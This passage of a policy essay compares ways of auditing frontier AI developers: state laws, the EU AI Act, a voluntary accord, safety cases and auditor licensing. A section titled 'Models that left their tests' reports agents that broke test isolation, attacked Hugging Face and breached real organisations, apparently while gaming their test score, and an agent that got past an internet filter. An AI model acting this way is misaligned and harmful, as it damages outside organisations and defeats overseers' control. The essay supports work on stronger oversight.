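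The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. The law calls the auditor a "third party". *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) would call it a second party, because the paper uses "third party" only for organisations that have no contract with the developer, such as universities, regulators and newspapers.

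The auditor may see all the materials it reasonably needs, although the company can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy that leaves out trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. It must also describe the kind of information it removed. The state's emergency agency and attorney general are entitled only to the redacted copy, although another clause covers the possibility that they obtain a full one.

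Some of the law's provisions don't depend on the auditor. Developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from their internal use of models, and must not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

**California.** Two laws signed in September 2026 regulate auditors without requiring developers to use them. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). To qualify, an auditor must be able to assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable ways to measure them. This comes closer than the Illinois law does to checking whether the tests work, so these auditors might catch dangers that Illinois's mandatory audits could miss.

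From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone conducting certain AI audits to register with the state. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not evaluate systems they helped to build, and must tell the client what they were unable to examine. This deals with one of Blewett and O'Keeffe's complaints about safety consultants in South Australia. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version bars them only during the audit.

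The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce any systemic risks. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also demand access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer has no say in choosing these experts, so the EU's power is the least vulnerable of the six arrangements to a friendly auditor. But the EU has a power to investigate rather than a yearly audit, and New York City's experience with hiring software suggests that a regulator may rarely use such a power. Hartmann and colleagues also criticise the Act for giving researchers and civil society no right of access to models and data, so they depend on what companies choose to share.

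On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary safety accord, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promises to control its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the process.

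Under the accord, the outsider is supposed to assess whether the safeguards work, not just check paperwork. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single way of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's claim that its steps will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". Power argued that the main function of an audit was to produce this kind of comfort. The accord also leaves open the option of making its steps law later.

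Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Someone who is there every week could notice things that a visiting auditor would miss, such as staff skipping a test before a deadline. But embedded evaluators may come to see the staff as colleagues. In Short, Toffel and Hugill's factory data, audit teams recorded fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before. A promise to admit evaluators is also worth little unless they can publish bad news without the company's permission. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

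### Models that left their tests

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack on its systems. Four days later OpenAI found that its own agents (models that can carry out a series of actions by themselves) had probably done it during a test of their hacking skills, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

At the end of that month, Anthropic also disclosed that three of its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on internet access during training, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

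| Intended safeguard | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI isolated its test agents from one another | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| OpenAI's hacking test was separate from real systems | About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's tests were separate from real organisations | Three models breached three organisations |
| OpenAI restricted internet access during training | An agent got past the filter and questioned an outside chatbot |

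The figures on the agents come from METR, which investigated the attack with OpenAI's cooperation. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. If so, the attack was itself a kind of goal displacement, because the agents pursued the score outside the test meant to measure their skill.

An auditor who visited either company in June could have found a written rule that tests must run in isolation, a diagram of the isolated system and the signature of the person responsible. The auditor would have discovered the problem only by trying to reach the outside world from inside a test. The two checks differ in roughly the same way as reading Esso's manual at Longford and asking an operator there what to do when the warm oil stopped flowing.

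These disclosures show that written safeguards and actual ones can differ, even at companies that put a lot of money and attention into safety. They don't show that frameworks are useless, because a developer without one might have had more breaches or kept quiet about them. OpenAI also stopped the affected training run in September and paused other work with its most capable models.

The Illinois law might not have required developers to report any of them. It covers incidents that cause death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A breach that hurts nobody would have to fit this second category, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether it met each of the conditions.

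### The dispute over auditing process

Critics of the new audits expect them to become checklists. Mökander, who broadly favours auditing AI, also warns that safety audits can become box-ticking exercises, which waste resources and can create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely. A company that believes an audit has dealt with a risk may stop looking for it, as Esso's board perhaps did after its good report.

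They also expect auditors to be captured. Hartmann and colleagues use the term *audit capture* for a company using its market power against its auditors. Frontier AI seems especially prone to this because auditors have so few potential clients there. Losing one client does little harm to a firm that audits 300 factories, but a firm that audits three AI developers would lose a third of its clients if one left, and the other two would learn why the client left.

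Defenders of process audits can answer that there is nothing else to audit. Nobody can rank developers by the number of catastrophes they have caused, and it would be absurd to wait for enough catastrophes to do so. Telling which of the chemical plants in the first section was safer took far more than 25 years of records, even though the plants stayed the same. AI developers replace their models every few months, so even a long clean record would be little evidence that the next model is safe. To act before a disaster, regulators have to look at how the company works.

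This argument is right about catastrophes, but it does not justify every process audit. Regulators can also count much more common events that have some of the same causes, such as models getting out of test environments. An auditor could record how often this happens, how long the company takes to notice, whether an outsider notices first, and whether it happens again after the company says it has fixed it. By these measures, OpenAI's September incident is worrying because it came only about two months after the July attack.

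A low count of near misses may only mean that nobody is reporting them, as at Longford. An auditor could check by staging unannounced test escapes and counting how many the company's monitoring catches.

A more modest defence of process audits is that, even if they only made companies keep decent records, they might make better audits possible later. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, write that AI developers often keep poor records because documentation takes time and many consider it optional in such a fast-moving industry. If nobody recorded which version of a model the testers used, no outsider can judge the test. The American certification study also suggests that process audits can help, at least in preventing ordinary injuries.

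### Safety cases

AI developers could also write safety cases, like those Victoria required from hazardous plants after Longford. A safety case requires the company to state its claims and justify them, rather than complete a regulator's list.

A developer might argue in a safety case that its model will not help anyone make a biological weapon, for three reasons. The model lacks the knowledge. If it turns out to have the knowledge, a filter will block the answer. If someone gets past the filter, staff will notice and cut off the account. Each reason needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge the weakest. If Anthropic or OpenAI had written such an argument about its hacking tests, one step would have been the claim that agents could not reach real systems, and a reviewer could have asked whether anyone had tested that claim.

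The structure also exposes assumptions. If each of the three protections fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If a single trick defeats both the filter and the monitoring, the figure becomes one in a hundred. In that case, a company that multiplied the three rates without checking for such a trick would underestimate the risk by a factor of ten.

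Safety cases can also become theatre when their authors already believe the conclusion and so tend to collect evidence for it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, even though it had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and that this assumption had turned the safety case into paperwork.

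With AI, the reviewer would also have less established knowledge to rely on. Engineers know roughly the temperature at which a given steel becomes brittle, but Verma and colleagues report that AI auditing still lacks standard tools and metrics. A developer and a reviewer could therefore disagree about whether a test proves anything and have no accepted way to settle it. It also matters what happens when the reviewer is unconvinced. Victoria made a regulator responsible for the review, but in Illinois a developer can release a model without anyone approving its safety argument.

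### Deeper access and licensed auditors

Many outside testers have only black-box access, which means they can send questions to a model and read its answers. Hartmann and colleagues agree with earlier researchers that this is not enough. An auditor who sees only the answers may be unable to tell whether a model refused because it lacked the knowledge or because a filter stopped it. The difference would matter a great deal if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter. Deeper access would let the auditor switch off the safeguards, examine the training data or study the model's internal workings.

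Access to a model's inner workings also creates a security risk, because a thief could obtain them through anyone who has access. Companies therefore have good reason for some of the restrictions that Illinois permits, but they can also use security as an excuse for excessive ones. Access also helps only people with the skills to use it. Many of them have probably worked for one of the developers or hope to, and experts still understand the internal workings of these models poorly.

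Other proposals concern who may audit. A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and supervise organisations to audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of a similar idea. Licensing could keep out incompetent auditors and let the government punish dishonest ones. But developers would still choose among the licensed auditors, and Gujarat's pollution auditors recorded false readings even though they were certified and could be removed.

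The reward for passing an audit also matters. The first version of California's SB 813 would have protected developers from civil lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Private bodies would have issued the certificates, so a developer facing a billion-dollar lawsuit would have had a strong reason to find a lenient certifier. The enacted law makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. A later analysis for the California State Assembly described the verifiers as, in effect, super-auditors who could judge whether a model went beyond the minimum requirements. AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. Without immunity, a developer has less to gain from a false certificate, but also less reason to ask for an audit.

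Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor. The law already charges large developers a share of what it costs the state to administer it. The state could collect the auditors' fees in the same way, assign the auditors itself and have someone repeat part of their work, much as the researchers did in Gujarat.

### Analogy and evidence

Most of the advice on how to audit AI developers is based on analogies with other industries. Nobody has randomly assigned auditors to frontier developers, compared audited developers with similar unaudited ones, or shown that a safety case made a model less dangerous. The finding that auditors report more honestly when the client neither chooses nor pays them comes from pollution audits in India. The evidence that certification reduces injuries comes from American workplaces, and the evidence on hidden violations comes from clothing factories. New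 York's hiring law provides evidence on AI audits, but it applies to employers, most of whom buy their software from someone else.

Mökander warns that analogies can carry unnoticed assumptions from one field into another. The Gujarat analogy assumes that a second person can measure the same thing, but two competent teams could test the same AI model for dangerous knowledge and get different results because one wrote better questions.

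The evidence from AI developers is narrower but more direct. Outside testers have caught models cheating and shown that a developer's choice of test conditions can change a score severalfold. The 2026 disclosures established that isolation can fail at two leading companies. METR's investigation showed that outsiders with access and the company's consent can reconstruct afterwards what went wrong. This evidence does not show whether routine audits would have prevented the breaches.

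The Illinois audits will be the first chance to see how such audits work in practice. The state could ask a second auditor, not chosen by the developer, to repeat part of each audit. There are too few developers for an experiment like the one in Gujarat, but if the two auditors kept reaching different conclusions about the same company, the state would have good reason to stop letting developers choose their own auditors.
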